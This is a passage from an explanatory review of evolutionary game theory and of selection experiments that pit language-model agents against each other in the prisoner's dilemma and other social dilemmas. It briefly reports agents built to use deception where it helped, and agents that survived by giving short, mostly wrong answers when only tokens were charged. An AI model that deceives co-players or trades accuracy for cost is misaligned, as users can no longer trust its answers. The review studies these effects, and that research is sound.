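| Above 5% | In between nearly all the time |

Cooperation usually ended because reciprocating strategies drifted until they were too lenient, which allowed defectors to invade. In large populations, mutation maintained a variety of strategies that slowed this drift, but in populations of 100, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation.

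A change in how often players experiment can matter more than a change in the strategy itself. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that the mutation rate, the replacement rate and the players' memory determined whether evolution led to cooperation or defection.

### Extortion and why it fails to spread

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described *zero-determinant* strategies, which let one player enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. The name comes from the mathematics they used, in which a determinant equals zero. An *extortion* strategy uses this power to claim a multiple of the co-player's gain:

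extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (co-player's payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is greater than 1. The extortioner never earns less than its co-player over a long match. For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner was exploited | 1/2 |
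| Extortioner exploited the other | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against ALLC, this extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The co-player can raise its own payoff by cooperating more, but doing so raises the extortioner's payoff three times as much. *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) quotes Press and Dyson's conclusion that an "evolutionary player's best response is to accede to the extortion".

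That conclusion concerns one player adapting to a fixed extortioner. In a population, extortioners also meet each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so two extortioners eventually both defect forever. The average payoffs per round in a very long match are:

| | against ALLC | against extortioner | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 | 1.91 | 3 |
| **Extortioner** | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |
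| **TFT** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

An extortioner can invade a population of ALLC players, but ALLC can also invade a population of extortioners, because it earns 1.91 a round against them while they earn 1 against each other. In the replicator equation, a mixture of the two settles at 5/9 ALLC and 4/9 extortioners. A rare TFT player cannot invade this mixture, because it would earn about 2.11 a round while the others earn about 2.52. ALLD can invade, since it earns 5 against ALLC and 1 against extortioners, which averages about 3.22 in this mixture. It drives out ALLC, leaving extortioners and defectors who earn 1 each. TFT can then spread, because it also earns 1 against them but earns 3 against other TFT players.

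Adami and Hintze found a similar weakness in another kind of zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the co-player's payoff at 2 points a round. It beats WSLS by about 2.45 to 2 when they meet, but two WSLS players earn 3 each when they play each other. In the replicator equation, the zero-determinant strategy went extinct against WSLS even when it began with 90% of the population. Simulations of 1,024 players with two less extreme starting mixes also favored WSLS.

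An exception is a strategy that can recognize its own kind. Adami and Hintze considered one that cooperates with copies of itself and uses the payoff-fixing strategy against everyone else. It displaces ALLD once it makes up more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived because opponents can evolve to counter the recognition, for instance by imitating the signal it relies on. Extortion can also succeed in very small populations, because with only two players a strategy just has to outscore the other.

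### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replied that other zero-determinant strategies do well in populations. A *generous* strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation as its baseline, instead of the payoff for mutual defection, and takes the larger loss when cooperation breaks down. For example, it might accept a score that falls short of 3 points per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as its co-player's does. Against ALLD, this strategy cooperates in two of every nine rounds and earns about 0.78 points per round, while ALLD earns 1.89. ALLD scores higher but would have earned 3 by cooperating, as two generous players do when they meet.

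Too much generosity lets other strategies invade. Stewart and Plotkin studied a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs only slightly affected reproduction. In a large population, generous strategies of this kind resisted every mutant as long as they lost no more than about twice what the co-player lost. "Resisted" means that a mutant's chance of taking over was at most 1/N, where N is the population size, so drift could still replace them.

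In simulations that allowed any memory-one strategy, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as they would have by chance, that is, in proportion to the fraction of all possible strategies that lie in this region. This is strong evidence that selection favors generosity, but it doesn't mean that populations spent most of their time there, because that fraction may be tiny.

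### What an evaluator has to assume

A stability test needs a list of alternative strategies, or mutants, and the choice can bias the result. García and Traulsen criticize the common set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT because two of the three begin by cooperating. When they included every deterministic strategy that responds only to the co-player's last move, cooperation fell modestly. One of the added strategies, which cooperates once and then always defects, could become about as common as ALLD. An evaluator should also include mutants that behave identically to the tested strategy until somebody defects, because they can enter the population by random drift.

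The 1/17 threshold assumes that every player is equally likely to meet every other player. If rare TFT players meet each other in more than 1 in 21 of their matches, they earn over 10 on average and can invade ALLD however few they are. The network of contacts also affects which strategies survive. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) found that extortion always died out when players on a network copied more successful neighbors. It could survive alongside four other strategies when players instead switched to whatever would earn more against their current neighbors. *Public goods games on any population structure* notes that when some players have more contacts than others, a mutant's chance of taking over generally depends on where it first appears.

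For AI agents, it isn't obvious how to define the population size, N. If one company runs a million copies of an agent and updates them all together, they behave more like one member than a million. N should probably be the number of independent decision-makers, which may be small enough for luck to strongly affect whether a strategy spreads.

The error rate determines whether always cooperate (ALLC) ties with tit-for-tat (TFT) or has an advantage over it. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how often the deployed agents make mistakes, including misread replies and moves that vary because of sampling.

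The replicator equation and the Moran process both assume that strategies spread because they earn more. Zheng and colleagues review models in which players learn from their own results, without seeing what anyone else earns. In one such model of the prisoner's dilemma, players learn win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) and sustain cooperation if they value both past experience and future payoffs, but defect if they are short-sighted or ignore experience. If users choose AI agents mainly by price or habit, an agent's score in a game may be a poor predictor of whether it will spread.

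## Selection experiments with language-model agents

The stability results so far concern simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, in experiments with four steps:

1. Obtain strategies from one or more models.
2. Play them against each other, in pairs or larger groups.
3. Let the strategies that earn more spread, by copying them or by removing the ones that earn least.
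4. Repeat, then record which strategies remain and how well the population does.

An ordinary tournament stops after the second step. Continuing past that step can change the ranking. In *CoopEval* (2026), one model was second-best in an equal mix of models but second-worst once the population had adapted.

### Fixed strategies and new ones

Most of these experiments start with a fixed set of strategies and change only how common each one is. This takes little compute, and the result without selection is easy to calculate. For example, in a Moran process where all strategies earn the same, each takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. However, these experiments can't produce strategies that weren't in the starting set.

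In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used three types of agent built on the open-weight model Kimi K2. One tried only to maximize its payoff, another did so while avoiding deception, and the third used deception where it helped. Each agent submitted a program that could read the other player's program before choosing its moves. The agents played ten matches in a row and could rewrite their programs after each one.

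The researchers averaged the payoffs for every pairing of types and put them into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can gain by taking each other's coins, the plain payoff maximizers always took over. The agents rewrote their programs during the matches, but the average payoffs stayed fixed afterwards, so the cooperative agents had no chance to write a defense if deceptive agents became common.

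Other experiments introduce new strategies during selection, for instance by asking a model to write one after reading those of the most successful agents. This is closer to how developers work, but the results are harder to interpret because the model may change a strategy in ways unrelated to that strategy's payoff.

### Starting mix and noise in two-player games

Willis and colleagues used the aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs described earlier. Each of the 12 agents in a population had one of the three attitudes and drew a new program with that attitude for every match, so one unusually good program couldn't take over by itself. Before each step of a Moran process, every agent played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. The process continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

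Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash), and increased the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. Each model received three styles of prompt. One described the game directly, one also asked the model to criticize and rewrite its strategy, and one disguised the game as a realistic scenario. The table summarizes the 12 combinations of model and prompt. "Noise" means that each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

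| Starting mix | Noise | Runs won by aggression, average (range) | Expected without selection | Combinations in which cooperation won most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No | 13% (2–27%) | 33% | 10 of 12 |
| Equal shares | Yes | 29% (14–40%) | 33% | 7 of 12 |
| Two thirds aggressive | No | 42% (12–65%) | 67% | 3 of 12, plus one tie |
| Two thirds aggressive | Yes | 65% (52–77%) | 67% | 0 of 12 |

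The neutral attitude won most often in the two exceptions in the first row. Cooperative and neutral programs usually cooperate with each other, so which of them wins is often largely due to chance. How often aggression wins is more informative.

Aggressive agents won more runs when they started as the majority than as the minority, but only because there were more of them at the start. Without noise, an aggressive majority won a smaller fraction of runs than its starting share of the population in all 12 combinations, so selection still worked against aggressive agents.

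Noise brought the results much closer to the starting shares. Willis and colleagues suggest that it hides aggression, because a player who suffers an unexpected defection can't tell whether it was deliberate and so has less reason to retaliate. Noise also made the payoffs more alike, which gives chance more influence on who wins. Against a cooperative program, GPT-4o's rewritten cooperative programs earned 0.42 points a round more than its aggressive ones without noise, but 0.14 more with it. Noise therefore seems to have weakened selection in most cases without giving aggression an advantage. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised scenario, where aggression won 40% of the noisy runs when it started with an equal share and 77% when it started with a majority.

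The starting mix matters most when aggression is the best response to itself. GPT-4o's aggressive programs, written from the direct prompt, earned 1.81 points a round against each other, while programs with the other two attitudes earned 1.55 against them. With eight aggressive agents and four others, these payoffs give every agent about 1.94 points a round, so no attitude has an advantage at the start. Aggression won 66 of the 100 runs, almost exactly its starting share of two-thirds.

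Aggressive agents would need to make up about 76% of a very large population to break even. They need a smaller share in a population of 12 because an agent doesn't play itself. Each of the eight aggressive agents meets only seven other aggressive agents, while each of the other four meets all eight.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned only 1.00 point a round against each other, while its cooperative programs earned 1.89 against them. An aggressive majority won only 12% of runs without noise, but this rose to 59% when Claude criticized and rewrote its programs. The aggressive programs' average earnings rose from 61% to 91% of what the cooperative ones earned. A developer who asks a model to improve its strategies could therefore make aggression more competitive, although the effect was small for GPT-5.4 Mini, where the share of runs won by an aggressive majority rose only from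 22% to 28%.

With 500 runs, these percentages have a margin of error of about 4 points. But every run for a given model and prompt used the same 75 programs, so the margin doesn't account for the different programs the model might write if prompted again.

### Models that choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had the models choose each move themselves. They ran seven tournaments, in which the models made 31,949 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten standard strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. After everyone had played everyone else, the number of copies of each strategy changed as follows:

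new copies = old copies × (strategy's score per move / average score)²

The researchers rounded the results to whole numbers, kept the total at 24, and repeated the process until they had played five phases. The table shows the final number of copies in three tournaments with the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | GPT-4o mini | Most common standard strategy |
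|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | All still at 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit-for-tat, 8 |

The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays a best response.

Rounding is a simpler explanation for the unchanged population in the second row than the balance between cooperation and exploitation that Payne and Alloui-Cros propose. A strategy with two copies must score about 12% above average to gain a third copy and about 13% below average to lose one. Smaller differences don't change the number of copies, even if they recur in every phase.

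In the tournament with a 75% chance of a match ending after each round, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini cooperated in 2% and spread. Their average scores were almost the same, at 2.17 points a move for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini. These averages are misleading because GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when many cooperators remained. Gemini kept playing after most of them had gone, and two defectors earn only 1 point each.

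For the seventh tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros dropped all the standard strategies except the Bayesian program and a random player, and added Claude 3 Haiku. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Each tournament was run only once, so differences of one or two copies may be due to luck.

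### Larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either collectively or selfishly. The models had written 512 programs for each attitude in each game. Users played in groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds at a time, and their programs received only the number of other players who had cooperated.

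The agents played three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

After four games, each user looked at one other user, picked at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability:

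1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. The parameter β sets how strongly this gap affects copying. With β set to 1, as in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful user half of the time and a more successful one at most 73% of the time. Selection was therefore weak in each generation, but each simulation ran for 2,000 generations. Users also occasionally switched model or attitude at random.

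The next table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest. Without selection, about half of the users would be collective, because random switches favor neither attitude.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
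|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games and welfare was very low. Willis, Zhao and colleagues suggest that collective users survive better in small groups because some of those groups contain only collective users. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four but practically never in groups of 64. By their reasoning, playing more games per generation should weaken the effect by averaging out lucky groupings, but increasing the number of games from four to 16 barely changed the results.

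Another likely reason is that the larger groups faced a harsher dilemma. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would keep this return constant and show whether size matters by itself.

The attitudes users choose are also an imperfect guide to the group's welfare. When the researchers raised β to 4, only 12% of users in the small common-pool groups chose the collective attitude, but welfare was 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which harvested little enough to preserve the resource. Groups of 64 reached only about half of the maximum welfare even when every member used Gemini's collective programs.

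### Why the results conflict

When strategies started with equal shares of the population, selection usually worked against aggression in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment but favored selfishness in most of Willis, Zhao and colleagues' games. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the selection method might explain the difference.

Population size may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because chance has more influence among 12 agents than among 512, which keeps the results closer to the starting shares. It can't explain why outcomes were worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four, because there were 512 users in both cases.

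The copying rule has a large effect, but its direction depends on which strategies earn more. In groups of 64, collective users made up 23% to 36% of the population when β was 0.25, but only 3% to 6% when β was 4. A higher β makes copying follow payoffs more closely, which hurt collective users in these games because selfish users earned more. In most of the two-player experiments, cooperative agents earned more, so following payoffs more closely should help them.

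Punishing individuals is much easier in a two-player game. A tit-for-tat player who retaliates harms only the player who defected. In an anonymous group, the only way to retaliate is to stop cooperating, which also harms the other cooperators and may lead them to defect too. This seems the best explanation for the two studies' conflicting results, although neither study varied the ability to punish while keeping everything else the same.

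However, being able to punish individuals may not be enough. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied groups of language-model agents that shared a fishery and could give up some of their own resources to punish each other. The agents also learned how well some of their peers were doing and voted on a shared rule for fishing. The researchers removed these last two features and measured how many rounds, up to 50, the group lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

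| What the agents could do, besides punish | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from peers nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
| Learn from peers only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote only | 27.1 rounds |

Learning from successful peers made little difference by itself. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate peers who do well in the short term, who in a fishery may be overfishing. They tested removing punishment only with simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation then declined faster.

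### Experiments that produce new strategies

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which new strategies appeared during selection. In each round, agents met in random pairs. One agent, the donor, could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, along with some earlier donations.

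Each generation had 12 agents. The six with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o.

Each model had only five runs, and cooperation did not develop in two of the Claude runs. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish this.

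In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's average resources increased and Gemini's fell. Gemini punished in 14% of encounters, which reduced everyone's resources, while Claude punished in 0.06%. The threat of punishment alone may have raised Claude's average, or the increase may have been due to chance.

Selection may not be the main reason Claude became more generous. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude may tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, regardless of which strategies earned the most. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out.

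### The neutral control

A *neutral control* repeats the experiment with selection switched off. Agents still disappear and models still rewrite the remaining agents' strategies, but payoffs no longer affect which agents disappear or which strategies get rewritten. Any remaining trend comes from the rewriting or from chance. Researchers can often calculate the neutral result for a fixed set of strategies, but they have to run the control when a model writes new ones, because nobody knows in advance how the model tends to change them.

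*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) included such a control. Each market had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 tried to solve the same arithmetic problem. They earned money for answering and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. Claude then created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

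In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The neutral control had no money. Two randomly chosen agents were removed each round, and Claude rewrote the prompts of other randomly chosen agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
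|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control, which did not reward accuracy. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons (p = 0.12), but with only ten runs, the experiment could easily miss a real trend. When Claude rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add instructions that encourage more careful work.

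Comparing final accuracy with the control instead of the first round changes the estimated effect of selection in both markets. With fines, accuracy rose by 57 points from the first round but finished only 27 points above the control, so a researcher without the control might credit selection with about twice as large an effect. With a charge for tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points from the first round but finished 57 points below the control, so a before-and-after comparison would understate the effect.

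The control replaced two agents per round, about as many as went bankrupt in the market with a token charge, but only 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt in the market with fines. More replacements mean more rewriting, so the control probably overstates how much accuracy would have drifted in the market with fines.

Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run, rather than each agent, as one observation in their tests, with ten runs per condition. Agents in the same run often share an ancestor. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, the whole final population descended from a single agent. Counting the 20 agents in such a population separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

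### Why people choose an agent

These experiments assume that agents spread because they earn more, but users choose AI models for many other reasons. Willis, Zhao and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and every other preference unrelated to payoffs. They present their results as a guide to possible risks rather than a forecast. None of these experiments used records of how people or companies choose agents.

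If users' other reasons were unrelated to payoffs or strategies, they would have an effect similar to lowering β. At a β of 0.25, selfish users still made up 64% to 77% of the population in groups of 64, and welfare was between 19% and 26%. Adding random preferences therefore slows the spread of selfish strategies but does not prevent it.

But real preferences are often systematic. Many companies may choose the cheapest model, or the one that comes with software they already use. If that model happens to be cooperative, cooperation could spread even though selfish agents earn more, and the reverse could happen too. This would resemble the drift in Pilgrim and colleagues' control, where a trait became more common without being more profitable.

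Users may also overlook a bad deal or a wrong answer, even though they can usually see what an agent costs to run. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market with a token charge, agents that gave short, mostly wrong answers survived because nothing penalized their mistakes. The researchers point out that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, and that people don't always check the answers.

The simulations also give little indication of how quickly any of this would happen. If users reconsidered their choice once a month, 2,000 generations would take about 167 years, and developers would replace their models many times in that period. To make a realistic forecast, researchers would need records of when users switched agents, what they switched to, and what they knew about other users' results. They could then estimate β from the data instead of assuming a value.

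## The same strategies judged by each measure

The measures described so far can rank the same strategies in different orders, even when they all use the same matches. Always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD) and tit-for-tat (TFT) are enough to show this. The payoff table from the opening section, with averages added, gives the row player's expected total per match:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT | Average |
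|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.67 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |

The next table puts the three strategies through each measure.

| Measure | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in an equal mix | 20 | 24.67 | 23 | ALLD |
| Average policy regret | 10 | 5.33 | 7 | ALLD |
| Matches won, drawn and lost | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | ALLD |
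| Worst-case payoff | 0 | 10 | 9 | ALLD |
| Co-player's gain from a best response | 20 | 0 | 0 | ALLD and TFT |
| Deviation rating | −6.04 | −3.32 | −3.32 | ALLD and TFT |
| Evolutionarily stable among the three | No | Yes | No | ALLD |
| Final share, starting from equal shares | 16% | 0% | 84% | TFT |
| Payoff against that final population | 30 | 19.8 | 30 | ALLC and TFT |

ALLD comes first or ties for first on seven of the nine measures, but it dies out when the three strategies start with equal shares of the population and compete.

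### How the numbers arise

The average payoff is what a player would earn if it met all three strategies equally often and nobody switched. ALLD leads only because it collects 50 points from ALLC. Without ALLC, ALLD would average 12 and TFT 19.5. If ALLC stayed and TFT were entered twice, TFT would also lead, by 24.75 to 22.

Policy regret is the payoff of the best fixed action against a co-player minus the strategy's own payoff against that co-player. The best fixed action earns 50 against ALLC, 10 against ALLD and 30 against TFT, an average of 30, so a strategy's average regret is 30 minus its average payoff. Regret therefore gives the same ranking as payoff when every strategy faces the same co-players, but it is more useful for locating mistakes. For example, all of ALLD's regret comes from the 16 points it gives up against TFT.

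A win-loss rating shows which strategy outscores which. ALLD beats both ALLC and TFT, and those two draw with each other, so the rating cannot separate them.

The worst-case payoff is what a strategy earns against the opponent that lowers its score the most. For all three strategies, that opponent is one that always defects. No strategy can guarantee itself more than 10 points, and TFT guarantees 9.

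The co-player's gain shows whether a co-player has a reason to stop copying the strategy. Against ALLC, a co-player can earn 50 by defecting instead of 30 by cooperating. Against ALLD or TFT, no strategy earns more than a copy does.

A deviation rating is what a player would lose by always using one strategy instead of following a coordinator's draw. With these payoffs, the most stable draw gives both players TFT with probability 21/53. Otherwise it gives one player ALLD and the other ALLC, with either assignment equally likely. A player who follows the draw earns 26.98 on average, compared with 23.66 for always playing TFT or ALLD and 20.94 for always playing ALLC. TFT and ALLD therefore tie, even though two TFT players earn three times as much as two ALLD players.

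The last two rows come from the replicator equation. At equal shares, the population averages 22.56 points. ALLD and TFT score above that and grow, while ALLC scores below it and shrinks. ALLD rises from 33% to about 39% of the population, but by then ALLC has fallen to 22%. With fewer ALLC players to exploit, ALLD declines until it disappears. The population's average payoff ends at 30 points.

This doesn't contradict ALLD's evolutionary stability, which applies only when almost everyone already defects.

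Marris and colleagues distinguish rating a strategy by its payoff at equilibrium from rating it by its share of the equilibrium. The distinction matters in the final population, where ALLC earns as much as TFT but has less than a fifth of TFT's share, because ALLC lost more while ALLD was still present.

### The same conflicts in larger tournaments

The conflict between points and wins in the three-strategy example also appears in much larger tournaments. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, with 200-round matches and the same payoffs. ALLD and Aggravater, which opens with three defections, won the most matches, about 162 out of 175 each. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins. The top scorer won only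 about 48 matches, and TFT won none.

Rapoport and colleagues also examined a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors. Programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points, with a rank correlation of −0.45 between wins and points.

*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) used the Moran process to test 164 strategies in pairs and ranked each by its average chance of taking over a population from a single member. ALLD came second in populations of two, 43rd in populations of three and 101st in populations of 14. As with extortion, outscoring the opponent is enough to succeed only in a population of two.

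Knight and colleagues also found that the best invaders were not the best at resisting invasion. In populations of 14, the best invader was a program trained to score points in tournaments. Collective Strategy was the best at resisting invasion but ranked 23rd as an invader. It cooperates once, defects once, and then cooperates only with opponents that opened the same way. Anyone claiming that a strategy does well under evolution should therefore say whether the strategy starts out rare or common.

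### CoopEval: six language models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* scored language models on three of these measures using the same matches. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection
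- a three-player public goods game
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

The models played single rounds and several versions meant to support cooperation. In the repeated version, they saw the last three rounds and knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers always ran 15 rounds, rather than ending matches at random, and weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it. Other versions let the models delegate their moves to a mediator or agree on binding payments. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

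They then calculated three scores for each model. The first is its average payoff in an equal mix of the models. The second is its payoff against the population left after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares. The third is its rank by deviation rating. The table shows the population's average payoff across all four games, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

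| Version | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Binding payments | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Selection lowered payoffs in single rounds because defecting earned more than cooperating. It eliminated GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The decline is small compared with the reported margins of 0.015 and 0.021, partly because the other models were already defecting almost every time, which left payoffs little room to fall.

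In the repeated games, models that cooperated reliably with each other earned more and spread. Most of the improvement came from the public goods game, where the average rose from 0.33 to 0.99, and the traveler's dilemma, where it rose from 0.36 to 1.00. The averages for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and trust game were already fairly high before selection, at 0.77 and 0.89. The overall average rose because pairings that had gone badly became rare during selection, not because any model became more cooperative.

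In two other versions, models met new co-players each round and could see their histories. These versions reached only 0.321 and 0.227 in an equal mix. The selection step could not be run on them because it requires a table of payoffs for each match-up, and a model's payoff in these versions depended on the whole group it played in.

### Where the rankings change

Selection hardly changed the ranking across the four repeated games combined. The two versions of Gemini held the top two places before and after selection, and GPT-4o and Qwen held the bottom two. Rankings varied more in individual games. The next table shows the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 2 points a round. The last column gives each model's average rank over the three repeats, so lower is better.

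| Model | Payoff in equal mix | Payoff after selection | Deviation-rating rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.815 | 1.932 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.812 | 1.866 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.772 | 1.923 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.771 | 1.974 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.747 | 1.833 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.701 | 1.799 | 4.7 |

Gemini without reasoning moved from fourth to first after selection, while Claude fell from second to fourth. GPT-4o was fifth on both payoff measures but second by deviation rating. None of these differences in rank is well established. The reported uncertainty is as large as 0.07 in the equal mix and 0.11 after selection, larger than most of the gaps between models. The researchers acknowledge that three repeats may be too few to establish a result for any single combination, and they draw their conclusions from averages.

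Selection can also magnify measurement errors. At each step, the benchmark multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to one. If a model had a constant advantage of 0.05 points over a rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's would grow about 150-fold (e⁵) over 1,000 steps. A 0.05-point error in the payoff table could therefore determine which models survive.

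Qwen was the model mentioned earlier that fell from second-best to second-worst in the public goods game with binding payments. That result seems to come from a single repeat. Averaged over all three repeats, Qwen ranked first in the equal mix, with 1.78 points, and third after selection, with 1.47.

Full cooperation in this game earns each player 1.5 points, the highest possible group average. A model can average more than that only if its co-players average less, so Qwen's lead depended on which co-players it had. Gemini without reasoning had a similar advantage across the four games with binding payments. It averaged 1.138 in the equal mix, more than it would earn under universal cooperation, but 0.999 after selection. ALLD loses its lead in the three-strategy example for the same reason: the players it profits from become rare.

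### What a fixed list leaves out

*CoopEval*'s selection test, like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, is limited mainly by its fixed payoff table, which means the six models don't learn from one step to the next and no new strategy enters. The test shows what would happen if users switched among these models and developers stopped making new ones.

One new entrant can change the ranking without changing any existing payoff. Suppose a *prober* joins ALLC, ALLD and TFT. The prober defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the co-player cooperates in the second round, the prober defects from then on. Otherwise, it starts TFT afresh.

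| | Average among the original three | Payoff against the prober | Average among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | 2.7 | 15.68 |
| ALLD | 24.67 | 16.84 | 22.71 |
| TFT | 23 | 28.8 | 24.45 |
| Prober | | 11.8 | 24.40 |

TFT now leads, with the prober just behind and ALLD third. ALLD continues to beat every other strategy head to head, so a win-loss rating would still rank it first.

The entrant can also disturb a population that looks settled. In the final mix of 84% TFT and 16% ALLC, a rare ALLD player earns 19.8 and can't invade. A rare prober earns about 32.3, while everyone else earns 30, because it exploits ALLC and quickly settles into cooperation with TFT. It spreads to nearly 4% of the population and reduces ALLC to about 1%. With so few ALLC players left to exploit, the prober then earns less than TFT and dies out. This leaves TFT with a larger share of the population, a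 result that couldn't have been predicted from the original table.

Some of the models left after selection in *CoopEval* might be as easy to exploit as ALLC. Their high payoffs show that they cooperate with each other, but few defectors remain to test whether they can be exploited. A researcher could check by training an exploiter against the final population, adding it to the payoff table and running selection again. If the models retaliate effectively, the exploiter will die out or learn to cooperate. If they don't, it could spread and bring the average payoff down from nearly 1 towards 0. *CoopEval* suggests that future work test purpose-built agents, including fine-tuned models and models with extra software around them.

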